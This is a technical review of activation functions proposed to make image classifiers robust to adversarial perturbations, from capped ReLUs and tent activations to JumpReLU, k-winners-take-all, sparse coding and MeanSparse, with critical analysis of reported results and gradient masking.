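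Results on ImageNet don't fit this pattern. Xie and colleagues found that SiLU, with a curvature of 0.5, beat softplus at α = 10, with a curvature of 2.5, by 3.6 points. On the curve that Yu and colleagues found for CIFAR-10, softplus should have done better. Similarly, raising CELU's α from 1 to 2 halves its peak curvature from 1 to 0.5 but lowered robustness by only half a point. Dai and colleagues also found plain SiLU the most robust function on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with 64.1% against 62.4% for Swish with a learned α and 60.5% for ReLU. Yu and colleagues tested only CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose images are 32 pixels wide, so their best curvature range of 4 to 10 may not apply to larger photographs.

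## The case for bounded and thresholded rectifiers

Smoothing a rectifier changes its shape near the corner but leaves large signals unchanged, so Softplus, Swish and GELU all grow without limit, as ReLU does. Bounded and thresholded rectifiers instead change which signals a unit passes on. ReLU passes on every positive pre-activation at full size, whether it is 0.001 or 1,000. A ceiling on the output would keep a perturbation from growing across layers, and a threshold would block small disturbances. Several of these designs are also claimed to provide robustness without adversarial training. They would then take much less computation to train than smooth activations, whose benefits depend on adversarial training.

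| Function | Formula | Output for a small positive z | Output for a very large z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped ReLU (bounded ReLU, ReLU6, S-ReLU) | min(max(0, z), β) | z | β |
| tanh | (e^z − e^(−z)) / (e^z + e^(−z)) | just below z | just below 1 |
| Decaying ReLU | max(0, z) / (1 + β max(0, z)²) | just below z | falls back towards 0 |
| Tent | max(0, δ − \|z\|) | just below δ | 0 |
| JumpReLU | z if z > κ, otherwise 0 | 0 | z |

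### What a ceiling can and can't limit

Zantedeschi and colleagues proposed the bounded ReLU as a defence in 2017. Erichson, Yao and Mahoney (2019) write in *JumpReLU* that it was meant to dampen large signals so that a perturbation could not accumulate from layer to layer.

As long as the weights stay fixed, a capped layer passes on at most as much change as a ReLU layer, because capping two numbers never moves them further apart. With a cap of 0.5, for example, outputs of 0.3 and 0.7 become 0.3 and 0.5. Unlike a ReLU layer, a layer capped at β also can't shift a pre-activation in the next layer by more than β times the sum of the absolute weights between them, however large the disturbance.

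But training can undo a low cap by rescaling the weights, just as it can undo a gentler slope. If each unit's incoming weights and bias are 100 times smaller and its outgoing weights are 100 times larger, a network with a cap of 0.01 computes the same function as one with a cap of 1, so it is just as vulnerable to adversarial examples. A low cap therefore helps only if something keeps the outgoing weights from growing, or if the cap is lowered after training.

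The bounded ReLU did badly when others tested it. Erichson and colleagues considered comparing their own function with it, but dropped it after poor preliminary results. They also cited another group's report that it performed weakly, but gave no figures for either finding.

### Bounded functions on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues tested several bounded functions in an appendix to their 2016 study of adversarial training on ImageNet. They repeated their single-step adversarial training of the Inception v3 classifier with ReLU6, which caps the output at 6, with tanh, and with a decaying ReLU at three values of β. Each training perturbation was one step towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. At β = 0.1, the decaying ReLU peaks at about 1.6 when z is about 3.2, and then falls. At β = 0.001, it peaks at about 16 when z is about 32, so it stays close to ReLU over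 a much wider range.

They attacked each network with the single-step method used in training and with two iterative methods, a targeted one that moves towards the least likely class and an untargeted one that raises the loss. The table gives attack budgets on the 0–255 pixel scale and accuracies in per cent.

| Activation | Clean | Single step, ε = 2 | Targeted iterative, ε = 2 | Untargeted iterative, ε = 2 | Targeted iterative, ε = 16 |
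|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 77.5 | 74.6 | 30.2 | 28.4 | 1.6 |
| ReLU6 | 77.7 | 71.8 | 39.8 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Decaying, β = 0.001 | 78.0 | 74.0 | 39.9 | 32.9 | 1.8 |
| Decaying, β = 0.01 | 77.4 | 73.6 | 36.2 | 30.0 | 1.6 |
| Decaying, β = 0.1 | 75.3 | 67.5 | 47.0 | 26.7 | 2.4 |
| tanh | 74.5 | 63.7 | 35.8 | 24.5 | 0.9 |

The two functions that restrict signals most, tanh and the decaying ReLU at β = 0.1, lost 2 to 3 points of accuracy on clean images. Kurakin and colleagues put the loss under single-step attacks at about 10–20%, or 7 to 13 percentage points across the four budgets they tried. But under the targeted iterative attack at the smallest budget, tanh gained 5.6 points and the decaying ReLU gained 16.8. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that such functions could be an additional defence against iterative attacks.

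This pattern is suspicious. If a network had fewer adversarial images within the budget, it should do at least as well under a crude attack as under a careful one. These networks did worse under the crude attack and gained only where the attack had to follow the gradient over several steps, as one would expect if the flat or falling stretches of the activation were sending those steps in the wrong direction. The networks had trained on single-step images, so fitting the training data less well could explain the loss on those images, but it wouldn't explain the gain.

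The two iterative attacks also give different results. At a budget of 2, the decaying ReLU with β = 0.1 kept 47.0% accuracy under the targeted attack but only 26.7% under the untargeted one. An attacker can choose either, so the decaying ReLU's robust accuracy is at most 26.7%, lower than the 28.4% that ReLU kept under its own worst attack. The 16.8-point gain came from the targeted attack, which worked badly against the decaying ReLU.

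The attacks were also short. Each step changed a pixel by 1, and the number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which allows only two or three steps at ε = 2. At ε = 16, with 20 steps, no network kept more than 2.4%, so these attacks were enough to show that none of the functions protects against perturbations of that size.

ReLU6 and the mildest decaying ReLU do somewhat better. At a budget of 2, they beat ReLU by 2.8 and 4.5 points even under the untargeted attack, and they lost no accuracy on clean images. They may offer a small real benefit, though results from an attack of two or three steps are weak evidence for it.

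### Very low caps: S-ReLU and D-ReLU

In *Is ReLU Adversarially Robust?*, Sooksatra, Hamerly and Rivas (2023) started with ReLU6 and lowered the cap to as little as 0.01. Their function was later called S-ReLU (static-max-value ReLU). They used only MNIST, a dataset of 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, because low caps stall the training of larger networks.

The first experiment measured how far adversarial images shift the outputs of each hidden layer. The shift became large with a high cap and stayed small with a low one. A low cap guarantees a small shift, since two outputs between 0 and 0.01 can't differ by more than 0.01. It also shrinks the differences that separate a 3 from an 8, so the measurement doesn't show that the perturbation has become smaller relative to the signal.

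The accuracy figures are more informative. Sooksatra and colleagues capped the activations in the second hidden layer of a two-hidden-layer network and attacked it with FGSM and ten-step PGD, both with a perturbation budget of 0.1 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. They also ran the Carlini–Wagner attack without a budget.

| Adversarial training | Cap | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | FGSM (%) | Carlini–Wagner (%) |
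|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 98.49 | 9.47 | 41.77 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.1 | 98.06 | 39.79 | 68.04 | 5.56 |
| None | 0.01 | 97.88 | 89.61 | 92.37 | 8.07 |
| PGD | None | 98.67 | 86.74 | 91.85 | 0.10 |
| PGD | 0.1 | 98.09 | 92.85 | 92.64 | 3.62 |
| PGD | 0.01 | 96.55 | 95.43 | 89.21 | 8.00 |

An attacker with no limit on perturbation size can turn any digit into any other, so the true accuracy under such an attack is zero. The 8% of images that survived in the last column are cases where the attack failed to find a perturbation that must exist. This is a reason to doubt the apparent result that a cap of 0.01 gave more robustness than adversarial training, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Sooksatra and colleagues nevertheless treated the rise from 0% to 8% as part of the trend towards greater robustness.

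The bottom row has a similar problem. The network kept 95.43% accuracy under ten steps of PGD but only 89.21% under a single FGSM step of the same total size. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 89.21%, which cuts its apparent lead over the uncapped network with the same training from 8.7 points to 2.5.

Both results are symptoms of gradient masking, which Sooksatra and colleagues treated as evidence of robustness. In one experiment, they ran PGD until the gradient reached zero and measured the distance from the original image. They took a short distance as a sign of robustness, reasoning that a gradient-based attacker could go no further. In another, they used the gradients of the class scores to compute each pixel's sensitivity. For a handwritten 5, the total sensitivity fell from 26.2 with ReLU to 7.4 with a cap of 1, and to exactly zero with a cap of 0.1. But the table shows that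 PGD still fooled the network on about six in ten images with a cap of 0.1, so a zero gradient at an image does not guarantee that the image is safe.

D-ReLU (dynamic-max-value ReLU), a successor from the same group, caps each unit's output at a value learned in training. The caps start at 100, and a penalty in the training loss lowers them. Despite the name, the caps are the same for every image once training ends. The group added D-ReLU in one extra layer just before the output and tested it without adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet. The attacks included three of the attack types in AutoAttack. For the gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-10, the budget was 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255.

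D-ReLU also improved accuracy under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and this is better evidence than any available for S-ReLU. It isn't decisive, because a random search also gets little guidance from class scores that barely move. Another reason for caution is that the group found the cap much less effective near the input than near the output. It should have worked well near the input if it stopped perturbations before they grew. Gradients travel backwards from the output, so one layer of saturated units there can block the gradient for the whole network. It's unclear whether anyone has retested S-ReLU or D-ReLU with the full AutoAttack.

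### Tent activations and open space risk

A capped unit still gives its maximum output for an extremely large input. Rozsa and Boult (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness by Reducing Open Space Risk via Tent Activations*, argued that it should output zero instead. Their tent activation peaks at a height of δ when z = 0, falls on both sides with a slope of magnitude 1, and is zero beyond ±δ.

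The argument comes from open-set recognition, the problem of classifying inputs when some of them may belong to no known class. Researchers in that field define open space as everything further than some chosen distance from every training example. The open space risk of a recognition function f is then

R(f) = (∫ f over open space) / (∫ f over the smallest ball containing the known regions).

Rozsa and Boult treated each unit as a small recogniser of this kind. In their account, ReLU has infinite risk because its response keeps growing as z increases. Although sigmoid and tanh are bounded, their risk is also infinite, because a constant positive response over an endless range adds up to infinity. The tent encloses an area of δ², so its risk is finite.

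It isn't obvious that open space has much to do with adversarial images, which differ from ordinary ones by tiny amounts. Rozsa and Boult answered that an adversarial image lies in open space because the network assigns it to a class whose training examples are far away. By that standard, though, any misclassified image would qualify, so the term doesn't help explain adversarial images. They also conceded that a real network's open space risk is bounded, because its weights and inputs are finite. Their measurements support the argument better. In an MNIST classifier with ReLU, PGD increased the size of the pre-activations in the last two activation layers, and with tent activations the distributions changed less. However, the perturbation budget was 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, which is large enough to be plainly visible.

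Rozsa and Boult trained δ with a penalty on its size, which narrowed the tents. They did not use adversarial training on any of the tent networks. They ran six attacks with full access to each network: FGSM, an iterative version of FGSM, PGD, DeepFool (which repeatedly approximates the network as linear and steps to the estimated decision boundary) and two versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28-10 with tents averaged 73.5% accuracy over the six attacks, compared with 41.8% for the same architecture with ReLU and PGD adversarial training. On MNIST, the averages were 91.8% and 76.8%, respectively.

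Average accuracy across attacks is the wrong summary, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. The average is also misleading here because DeepFool and one of the Carlini–Wagner attacks had no limit on how far they could change a pixel. DeepFool left the adversarially trained MNIST network with 2.1% accuracy, which lowered its average, but that result is little evidence of how robust the network is to changes within the perturbation budget.

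Rozsa and Boult also tested each network on adversarial images computed on an ordinary ReLU network. The MNIST result reverses if each network is judged by its lowest accuracy under any attack within the perturbation budget. The adversarially trained network was at least 91.5% accurate under all of these attacks. The tent network was 87.6% accurate under FGSM computed on itself, but only 73.9% accurate under FGSM computed on the ReLU network.

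Borrowed images should not lower accuracy more than images computed with full knowledge of the target. When they do, the target's gradients are misleading the attack. The same thing happened on CIFAR-10, by a smaller margin. The tent network had 85.3% accuracy on clean images, 84.6% under PGD computed on itself, and 83.9% under borrowed PGD images. Taken literally, these figures mean that PGD at roughly 8/255 lowered accuracy by less than one point. It is much more likely that the attacks failed than that ordinary training with a new activation in 2019 beat the best model in Bunzel's 2026 count, which reached 75%.

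The tent's shape suggests how gradient-based attacks could fail. With δ = 1, a unit at z = −0.1 outputs 0.9 and has a slope of +1. Based on that slope, raising z by 0.5 should raise the output to 1.4, but z passes the peak and the output drops to 0.6. With narrower tents, this happens after smaller steps, and more units fall outside the tent, where the slope is zero. On CIFAR-10, increasing the penalty on δ from 0.002 to 0.003 raised accuracy under PGD from 54.7% to 83.3%, while clean accuracy fell slightly. Such a sudden change is more consistent with the attack failing than with a gradual gain in robustness. Rozsa and Boult published before AutoAttack existed, and it's unclear whether anyone has since tested their networks with it or with an attack designed for tents.

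### JumpReLU: a threshold added after training

Erichson and colleagues instead blocked small signals with JumpReLU, which outputs z when z exceeds a threshold κ and zero otherwise. A signal above the threshold keeps its full value, whereas subtracting κ before an ordinary ReLU would reduce it by κ. The network trains with ReLU, which is the case κ = 0. The user then raises κ and checks accuracy on held-out images, without retraining.

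A threshold can block a disturbance or amplify it. Let κ = 0.4, and suppose that noise raises a unit's input from 0 to 0.3. ReLU would output 0.3, but JumpReLU still outputs zero. If noise instead lowers the input from 0.5 to 0.3, ReLU's output falls by 0.2, while JumpReLU's output falls by 0.5, a change 2.5 times as large. When the input is just above the threshold, a tiny decrease can reduce JumpReLU's output from about 0.4 to zero, so the ratio of output change to input change has no upper limit.

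The balance between the two effects depends on where the pre-activations lie. Suppose 100 units are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each rises by 0.01. With ReLU, the 40 units below 0.4 pass on 0.01 each, or 0.4 in total. With JumpReLU and a threshold of 0.4, 39 of those units still output 0 and one jumps from 0 to about 0.4, so the total is about the same. If more units lie near zero and fewer near the threshold, JumpReLU passes on less in total than ReLU. But the change comes in a few large jumps, and an attacker may be able to choose which units jump.

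The gradient doesn't reflect these jumps. At an input of 0.41 the slope is 1, so the gradient implies that changing the input by −0.02 will lower the output by 0.02, but the output actually falls by 0.41. An attack that relies on gradients can therefore miss the points where the network is most fragile.

Erichson and colleagues tested JumpReLU on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against PGD, DeepFool and a trust-region attack, which they used as a substitute for Carlini–Wagner because it needs less computation. They trained some networks normally and others on a mixture of clean and FGSM images. The table gives accuracy with ReLU and then with JumpReLU when the attacker knew the whole network, including κ.

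| Network and dataset | Training | κ | Clean (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-like, MNIST | Ordinary | 1.0 | 99.55 → 99.53 | 66.69 → 83.21 |
| AlexNet-like, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.4 | 89.46 → 87.52 | 6.38 → 18.56 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.07 | 94.31 → 92.58 | 0.37 → 0.95 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | With FGSM images | 0.07 | 93.72 → 93.01 | 60.43 → 67.89 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | With FGSM images | 0.06 | 91.69 → 90.12 | 53.98 → 59.66 |

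Raising κ increased robustness but lowered clean accuracy. At κ = 0.4, the AlexNet-like network lost 1.9 points of accuracy on clean images and gained 12.2 under PGD, though it still misclassified four in five of the attacked images. The more complex networks used much smaller thresholds, and JumpReLU barely helped the WideResNet with ordinary training. It helped the WideResNet already trained on adversarial images more, adding 7.5 points under attack and losing 0.7 on clean images.

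Even these gains were measured against a short attack of seven PGD steps on CIFAR-10. Erichson and colleagues showed that PGD needs more steps to fool a JumpReLU network as often as a ReLU network, and they counted the attacker's extra time as a benefit. The deterrent is slight, since seven steps took about five minutes in their tests, compared with four minutes for ReLU. Because PGD needs more steps against JumpReLU, accuracy after seven steps also overstates the JumpReLU network's robustness by more than the ReLU network's. The total perturbation budget is unclear from their settings, so the figures can't be compared with AutoAttack results at 8/255.

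The other two attacks had no fixed budget and fooled essentially every network, so Erichson and colleagues compared how large a perturbation each attack needed relative to the image. For the WideResNet trained on FGSM images, JumpReLU raised the average that the trust-region attack needed from 4.8% to only 6.1%, while DeepFool's average rose from 6.4% to 44.4%. Perturbations of about 6% were therefore enough to fool the network, and DeepFool's sevenfold increase mostly reflects how badly that attack performed. DeepFool relies on a linear approximation of the network, which hidden jumps in the activation function make inaccurate.

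Erichson and colleagues also tried drawing κ at random on every pass through the network, which raised the trust-region figure from 6.1% to 18.1%. They acknowledged that such defences obscure the gradient and provide no guarantees.

It's unclear whether anyone has retested JumpReLU with a stronger attack, such as one that keeps the threshold in the network but computes the gradient with a smoother slope. The most promising evidence is the modest gain on adversarially trained networks, where the threshold supplements a defence that already works. MeanSparse, the add-on fitted to the top CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's count, is a later example of such a threshold.

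## The case for sparse activations

A cap or a threshold acts on each unit separately, while other defences limit how many units in a layer respond to an image, or how many of their values can vary. An inactive unit contributes nothing to the gradient, so researchers hope that a network with fewer active units gives an attacker less to use.

In the three-unit network, silencing a unit can shrink the output as much as the damage. But a layer that keeps only its largest outputs loses less signal than the number of silenced units suggests. Suppose the pre-activations in a wide layer follow a normal distribution centred on zero, so ReLU leaves half of the units active. Keeping only the top tenth of the units leaves a fifth as many active. If the weights have random signs, the entries of the gradient shrink with the square root of the number of active units, to about 45% of their former size.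 The output shrinks only to about 81%, because the largest values contribute most of it, so the damage from an attack shrinks more than the output does. But if every unit pushes the output in the same direction, the output shrinks to 44% and the advantage disappears.

This estimate assumes that the same units stay active under attack. Of the two best-developed proposals for sparse activations, k-winners-take-all is designed to violate that assumption by making the set of active units change under the slightest perturbation, while sparse coding is designed to guarantee that the set stays within fixed limits.

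### k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the others to zero. They fixed the sparsity ratio γ instead of k because layers differ in size. A layer with N outputs keeps γN of them, rounded down. In a convolutional layer, the k largest values are chosen from all channels and positions together. The extra computation is small, since finding the k-th largest of N values takes time proportional to N.

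With k-winners-take-all, whether a unit stays active depends on all the other units in its layer. If a layer has outputs 0.90, 0.61, 0.60 and 0.10, and k = 2, only the first two units stay active. A perturbation that raises the third output from 0.60 to 0.62 switches the second unit off and the third one on. If a unit in the next layer gives the second and third units weights of 1 and −1, their joint contribution changes from 0.61 to −0.62. With ReLU, both units would stay active and the contribution would change from 0.01 to −0.01. The perturbation's effect is therefore about 60 times larger with k-winners-take-all.

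Xiao and colleagues wanted these jumps in the network's output, although they look like a weakness. Eliminating adversarial examples seemed to conflict with high accuracy, so they asked whether they could make the examples hard to find instead. A gradient describes the output only up to the next jump. If jumps lie close together around every image, an attacker can learn almost nothing from the gradient about how a permitted perturbation will change the output. By the definition of robustness from the first section, such a network is no more robust than before, because the harmful perturbations still exist.

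Xiao and colleagues supported the idea with a theorem about a single layer with random, normally distributed weights and zero biases. Let m be the number of inputs and l the number of units. Take any x′ that differs from x in direction, and let β be the squared length of the perpendicular part of the difference, divided by the squared length of x. If l is at least a constant times

(m/(γβ)) · log(m/(γβ)),

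then, with probability of at least 1 − 2^(−m), every x′ with a relative distance of β or more activates a different set of units from x. Wider layers therefore guarantee a change for smaller perturbations.

The required width is far greater than that of real networks. A CIFAR-10 image has m = 3,072 values. If their typical size is 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1, the largest perturbation at 8/255 gives β of about 0.004. With γ = 0.1, the expression comes to over 100 million units, before multiplying by the constant, while the widest layers of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 have about 65,000. However, the theorem's condition is stronger than the defence needs, because it covers every perturbation of that size at once. In practice, one swap among thousands of units is enough to cause a jump, and plots by Xiao and colleagues show the class scores jumping erratically as the perturbation grows.

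The jumps could also have made training impossible, because the output is discontinuous in the weights as well. A second theorem shows that in a sufficiently wide layer, different training images activate sets of units with no overlap, so training can fit each image almost independently despite the jumps. Real layers only approximate this separation, but Xiao and colleagues found that the training loss changed smoothly. Networks with γ below 0.2 converged slowly, so the team first trained them at 0.2 and then lowered γ by 0.005 every two epochs.

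The tests used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. The attacks were 40-step PGD, Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool, an iterative attack with momentum, and adversarial images generated against another network. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy followed by the lowest accuracy under any of these attacks, in per cent.

| Training | ReLU | k-winners, γ = 0.2 | k-winners, γ = 0.1 |
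|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9 / 0.0 | 91.7 / 3.9 | 89.3 / 13.1 |
| Adversarial, PGD | 83.5 / 43.6 | 81.4 / 47.4 | 78.9 / 50.7 |
| TRADES | 79.7 / 49.8 | 80.4 / 51.5 | 76.6 / 55.0 |
| Free adversarial training | 82.6 / 41.6 | 82.8 / 46.7 | 78.4 / 49.1 |

Free adversarial training reduces computation by reusing each gradient for both the attack and the weight update. At γ = 0.1, k-winners-take-all raised the adversarially trained networks' robust accuracy by 5 to 8 points and lowered their clean accuracy by 3 to 5 points. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it raised robust accuracy by 14 points with PGD training. Lowering γ below about 0.1 sharply reduced both robust and clean accuracy. Xiao and colleagues attributed the peak near γ = 0.1 to a trade-off in which a smaller γ makes the jumps larger but also spreads them further apart.

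Differences between the attacks suggest that much of the gain comes from attacks failing to find adversarial examples that exist. Against the PGD-trained ReLU network, Carlini–Wagner was the strongest attack and left 43.6% accuracy, compared with 46.3% for PGD. Against the matching k-winners network at γ = 0.1, it left 64.4%, 13 points more than PGD's 51.4%. The jumps in the k-winners network probably hindered Carlini–Wagner, and they may have hindered PGD to a lesser degree.

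Xiao and colleagues also checked for gradient masking by using adversarial images computed on other networks. The most damaging of these left the PGD-trained k-winners network with 67.2% accuracy, well above the 50.7% under direct attack, so the direct attacks had not failed completely. But transferred images are a weak test, and the equivalent ReLU network kept 61.6% under its own worst set. The results for ordinarily trained networks are more troubling, because an attacker who knew the defence would do better to compute images on a ReLU network than on another k-winners network. Images from a ReLU network cut a k-winners network's accuracy to 61.2%, while those from another k-winners network left it at 71.2%.

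In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), one way around non-differentiable defences. The attacker runs the real network forwards but replaces the non-differentiable component with a smooth function when computing the gradient. Xiao and colleagues expected BPDA to fail against k-winners-take-all, because they knew of no smooth approximation to it and thought any approximation error would build up from layer to layer. Attacks designed for k-winners-take-all later defeated it without using BPDA.

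They also compared their function with local winner-takes-all, an older, related function that divides a layer into small groups and keeps the largest output in each. With PGD training and a tenth of the outputs kept, the local function reached 71.4% clean and 46.6% robust accuracy, while theirs, which selects the largest outputs across the whole layer, reached 78.9% and 50.7%. Both functions leave the same number of units active, so that number alone doesn't determine accuracy.

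### Choosing the active units at random

An already trained network can also select its active units at random, as in stochastic activation pruning, which Dhillon and colleagues proposed in 2018. Each layer draws units repeatedly, with probability proportional to the size of their outputs, and sets the units it never draws to zero. It divides each remaining output by the unit's probability of being drawn at least once, which keeps each unit's average output unchanged.

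If a layer has two units with outputs 3 and 1 and makes two draws, the larger output has a 75% chance of selection on each draw and survives with probability 1 − 0.25² = 0.94. The smaller survives with probability 1 − 0.75² = 0.44, and when it survives, the layer raises it from 1 to about 2.3. The pruning therefore keeps large outputs nearly intact and makes small ones noisy. It is meant to defend against adversarial perturbations, which may rely on many small outputs and lose their effect when some of these vanish unpredictably. However, an attacker can average the gradient over many passes, and later work defeated the defence this way.

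Stochastic local winner-takes-all makes randomness part of the network during training. In Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis's *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness* (2021), each layer consists of small blocks of linear units, and only one unit per block passes its value on. The network picks this unit at random, with probabilities given by the softmax of the units' values. In a block with values 1.0 and 0.8, the unit with the larger value is picked only 55% of the time, so the same image can activate different units on each pass.

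The reported robustness is unusually high. Panousis and colleagues trained WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with PGD and compared it with published results for the same architecture with ReLU. Clean accuracy was 92.26%, compared with 85.41% for ReLU, and robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 84.3%, compared with 55.78%. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, accuracy was 82.60%. Even a network a tenth as wide scored 74.71%, about the same as the best of the 98 robust models in Bunzel's 2026 count.

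Panousis and colleagues recognised that randomness might have weakened the attacks, so they repeated AutoAttack's two versions of PGD, averaging each gradient over 20 passes. This lowered the widest network's accuracy to 79.00%, which they considered a negligible drop. But 20 passes may be far too few for a network that makes a random choice in every block and, in its convolutional layers, at every image position. They also suggested that the changing paths essentially obstruct an attacker. That could explain why an attack fails, but not why harmful perturbations would be rarer. RobustBench excludes networks with random components for this reason. Without an attack designed for these networks, 79% is only a loose upper bound on the network's accuracy under attack.

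### Sparse codes and the gap condition

Sparse coding takes the opposite approach and tries to prevent small perturbations from recruiting new units. The method represents an image as a combination of a few patterns, called atoms, from a larger dictionary. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, studied a classifier that first computes such a code and then applies a linear function to it. With the p atoms as the columns of a matrix D, each of length 1, the code of an image x is the vector z that minimises

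½‖x − Dz‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises differences between the image and its reconstruction Dz. The second penalises large codes and sets most entries of z exactly to zero. λ controls the strength of this second penalty.

Sparse coding is closely linked to activation functions. If the atoms are at right angles to one another, each entry of the code is the product Dᵢ·x shrunk towards zero by λ, or zero if the product is smaller than λ in size. For positive products, this is a ReLU unit with a bias of −λ. For a general dictionary, a standard algorithm finds the code by repeating a linear step and this shrinkage. Earlier work had interpreted the layers of a neural network as approximations to that process.

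The guarantee depends on how far the inactive atoms are from becoming active. Let r = x − Dz be the part of the image that the code leaves unexplained. Every active atom satisfies |Dᵢ·r| = λ, and every inactive atom satisfies |Dᵢ·r| ≤ λ. The difference λ − |Dᵢ·r| is therefore zero for active atoms and measures the remaining distance for inactive ones. The encoder gap τₛ(x) is the (s + 1)-th smallest of these differences across all p atoms. If it is positive, at least p − s atoms are inactive and at least τₛ away from becoming active.

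For example, let the atoms be the three coordinate directions, λ = 0.2 and x = (0.70, 0.30, 0.05). The code is (0.50, 0.10, 0), and the unexplained part is (0.20, 0.20, 0.05). Its entries are 0, 0 and 0.15 below λ, so τ₂ = 0.15. The third atom stays inactive under any perturbation with a Euclidean length below 0.15.

A short argument extends this to any dictionary. The unexplained part r is the point closest to x in a convex set, the set of vectors u for which no |Dᵢ·u| exceeds λ. Moving x by a distance ν therefore moves r by at most ν, and changes each |Dᵢ·r| by at most ν. If τₛ(x) is larger than ν, the same p − s atoms stay inactive, and the old and new codes differ only within the remaining s. The reconstruction Dz also moves by at most ν. Let ηₛ measure how far any s atoms are from being at right angles, with 0 meaning exactly so. The code then moves by at most

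ν / √(1 − ηₛ).

With ν = 0.1 and ηₛ = 0.36, this bound is 0.125. The score of a linear classifier whose weight vector has length 2 then changes by at most 0.25, so no such perturbation can alter an answer with a larger margin. The gap condition prevents atoms outside the allowed set of s atoms from becoming active, which could otherwise make the code much less stable. Any of the s atoms may still switch on or off.

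The shrinkage also matters because the coefficient of a newly active atom grows gradually from zero. In k-winners-take-all, a newly active unit enters at full size, so even a tiny perturbation can shift the output abruptly if it changes the active set.

Sparsity therefore helps here only under conditions that a designer has to balance. Raising λ widens the gap but makes the code fit the image less well. Raising s also widens it, but larger groups of atoms are harder to keep nearly at right angles, so 1 − ηₛ shrinks. Sulam and colleagues measured positive gaps for learned dictionaries on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. This improved on earlier theory, which was hard to verify on real images and assumed that an exactly sparse process had generated the data.

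They also proved a bound on how far the average loss under attack can differ between training images and new ones. It requires an encoder gap above 2ν on every training image, and its main term grows as

b√((d + 1)p/m),

where b is the largest possible loss, d the number of pixel values and m the number of training images. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this is smaller than b on the 60,000 MNIST training images only for dictionaries of up to 76 atoms. On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and 3,072 values per image, the limit is 16 atoms. For the large dictionaries that sparse coding normally uses, the bound says nothing useful about these datasets. The certificate for an individual image doesn't have this problem, but it covers only a code followed by a linear classifier, and it limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel.

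### Sparse projections of the image

In Steunou, Druilhe and Saue's *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025), "sparse" describes weights rather than activations. The paper compares two fixed linear projections, each placed in front of a small ReLU network. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the combinations of pixels that vary most across the training images, and each combination usually involves every pixel. Sparse PCA restricts each combination to a few pixels, so the projection has many zero weights, but its outputs are generally nonzero.

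If the classifier after the projection W is linear with weights u, the whole system is linear with gradient Wᵀu. An attacker who can change each pixel by ε can then shift the score by exactly ε‖Wᵀu‖₁, the formula from the first section. Steunou and colleagues argue that sparse projections make this norm smaller. For a single combination of pixels, a weight vector of length 1 spread evenly over all 784 pixels of an MNIST image has an ℓ1 norm of 28, while one spread evenly over 5% of them (39 pixels) has a norm of about 6.

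The advantage is less certain with many combinations. Steunou and colleagues used 100 to 200 combinations of 39 pixels each, so even with 100, each pixel appears in about five on average. Together, the combinations may still let an attacker exploit changes across the whole image. Under the paper's definitions, sparse PCA can't improve the general bound for perturbations of limited Euclidean length. PCA's combinations are at right angles and have length 1, so its projection never lengthens a perturbation. Sparse PCA keeps the unit length but drops the right angles, so its worst case is no better.

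Sparse PCA nevertheless did better in the experiments. On MNIST, FGSM with a budget of 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1 reduced the PCA classifier's accuracy to below 80%, while the sparse classifier stayed above 95%. At 0.2, the sparse classifier kept about 70% accuracy, while the PCA classifier fell almost to chance. Sparse PCA also had a clear advantage in distinguishing greyscale CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes from those of frogs. Its advantage was smaller under Euclidean attacks on MNIST, as expected from the bounds, and only slight under Square Attack on the aeroplane and frog images.

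These tasks are small. Steunou and colleagues used no adversarial training and compared sparse PCA only with ordinary PCA, which passes on the directions of greatest variation. The result supports using sparse weights at the input to limit an attacker who changes every pixel, but it provides no direct evidence about sparse activations inside a large classifier.

### MeanSparse

MeanSparse is the only one of these methods with gains on top of the strongest adversarially trained networks. It adds an operator before each activation function and needs no further training. In a convolutional network, one filter produces a whole channel of values, one for each image position. Let μ be the mean of a channel and σ its standard deviation, both measured over the training images. The operator replaces a value z by

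μ if |z − μ| ≤ ασ, and leaves z unchanged otherwise.

MeanSparse reduces the number of activations that differ from their channel's mean. The idea is that small deviations from the mean carry little information about the class but give an attacker many places to make small changes. The activations may all still be nonzero, so MeanSparse doesn't produce activation sparsity in the usual sense.

The MeanSparse operator is closely related to the sparse code. Suppose we replace the deviation z − μ with the number u that minimises ½(z − μ − u)² plus a fixed penalty c whenever u is not zero. Keeping the deviation (u = z − μ) gives a total of c, and dropping it (u = 0) gives ½(z − μ)², so it is best to drop every deviation whose magnitude is below √(2c). This is the MeanSparse rule with ασ = √(2c). The sparse code instead penalises the size of each entry, so it shrinks the entries it keeps. MeanSparse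 keeps them at full size and therefore jumps at the edge of the blocked zone, as JumpReLU does at its threshold.

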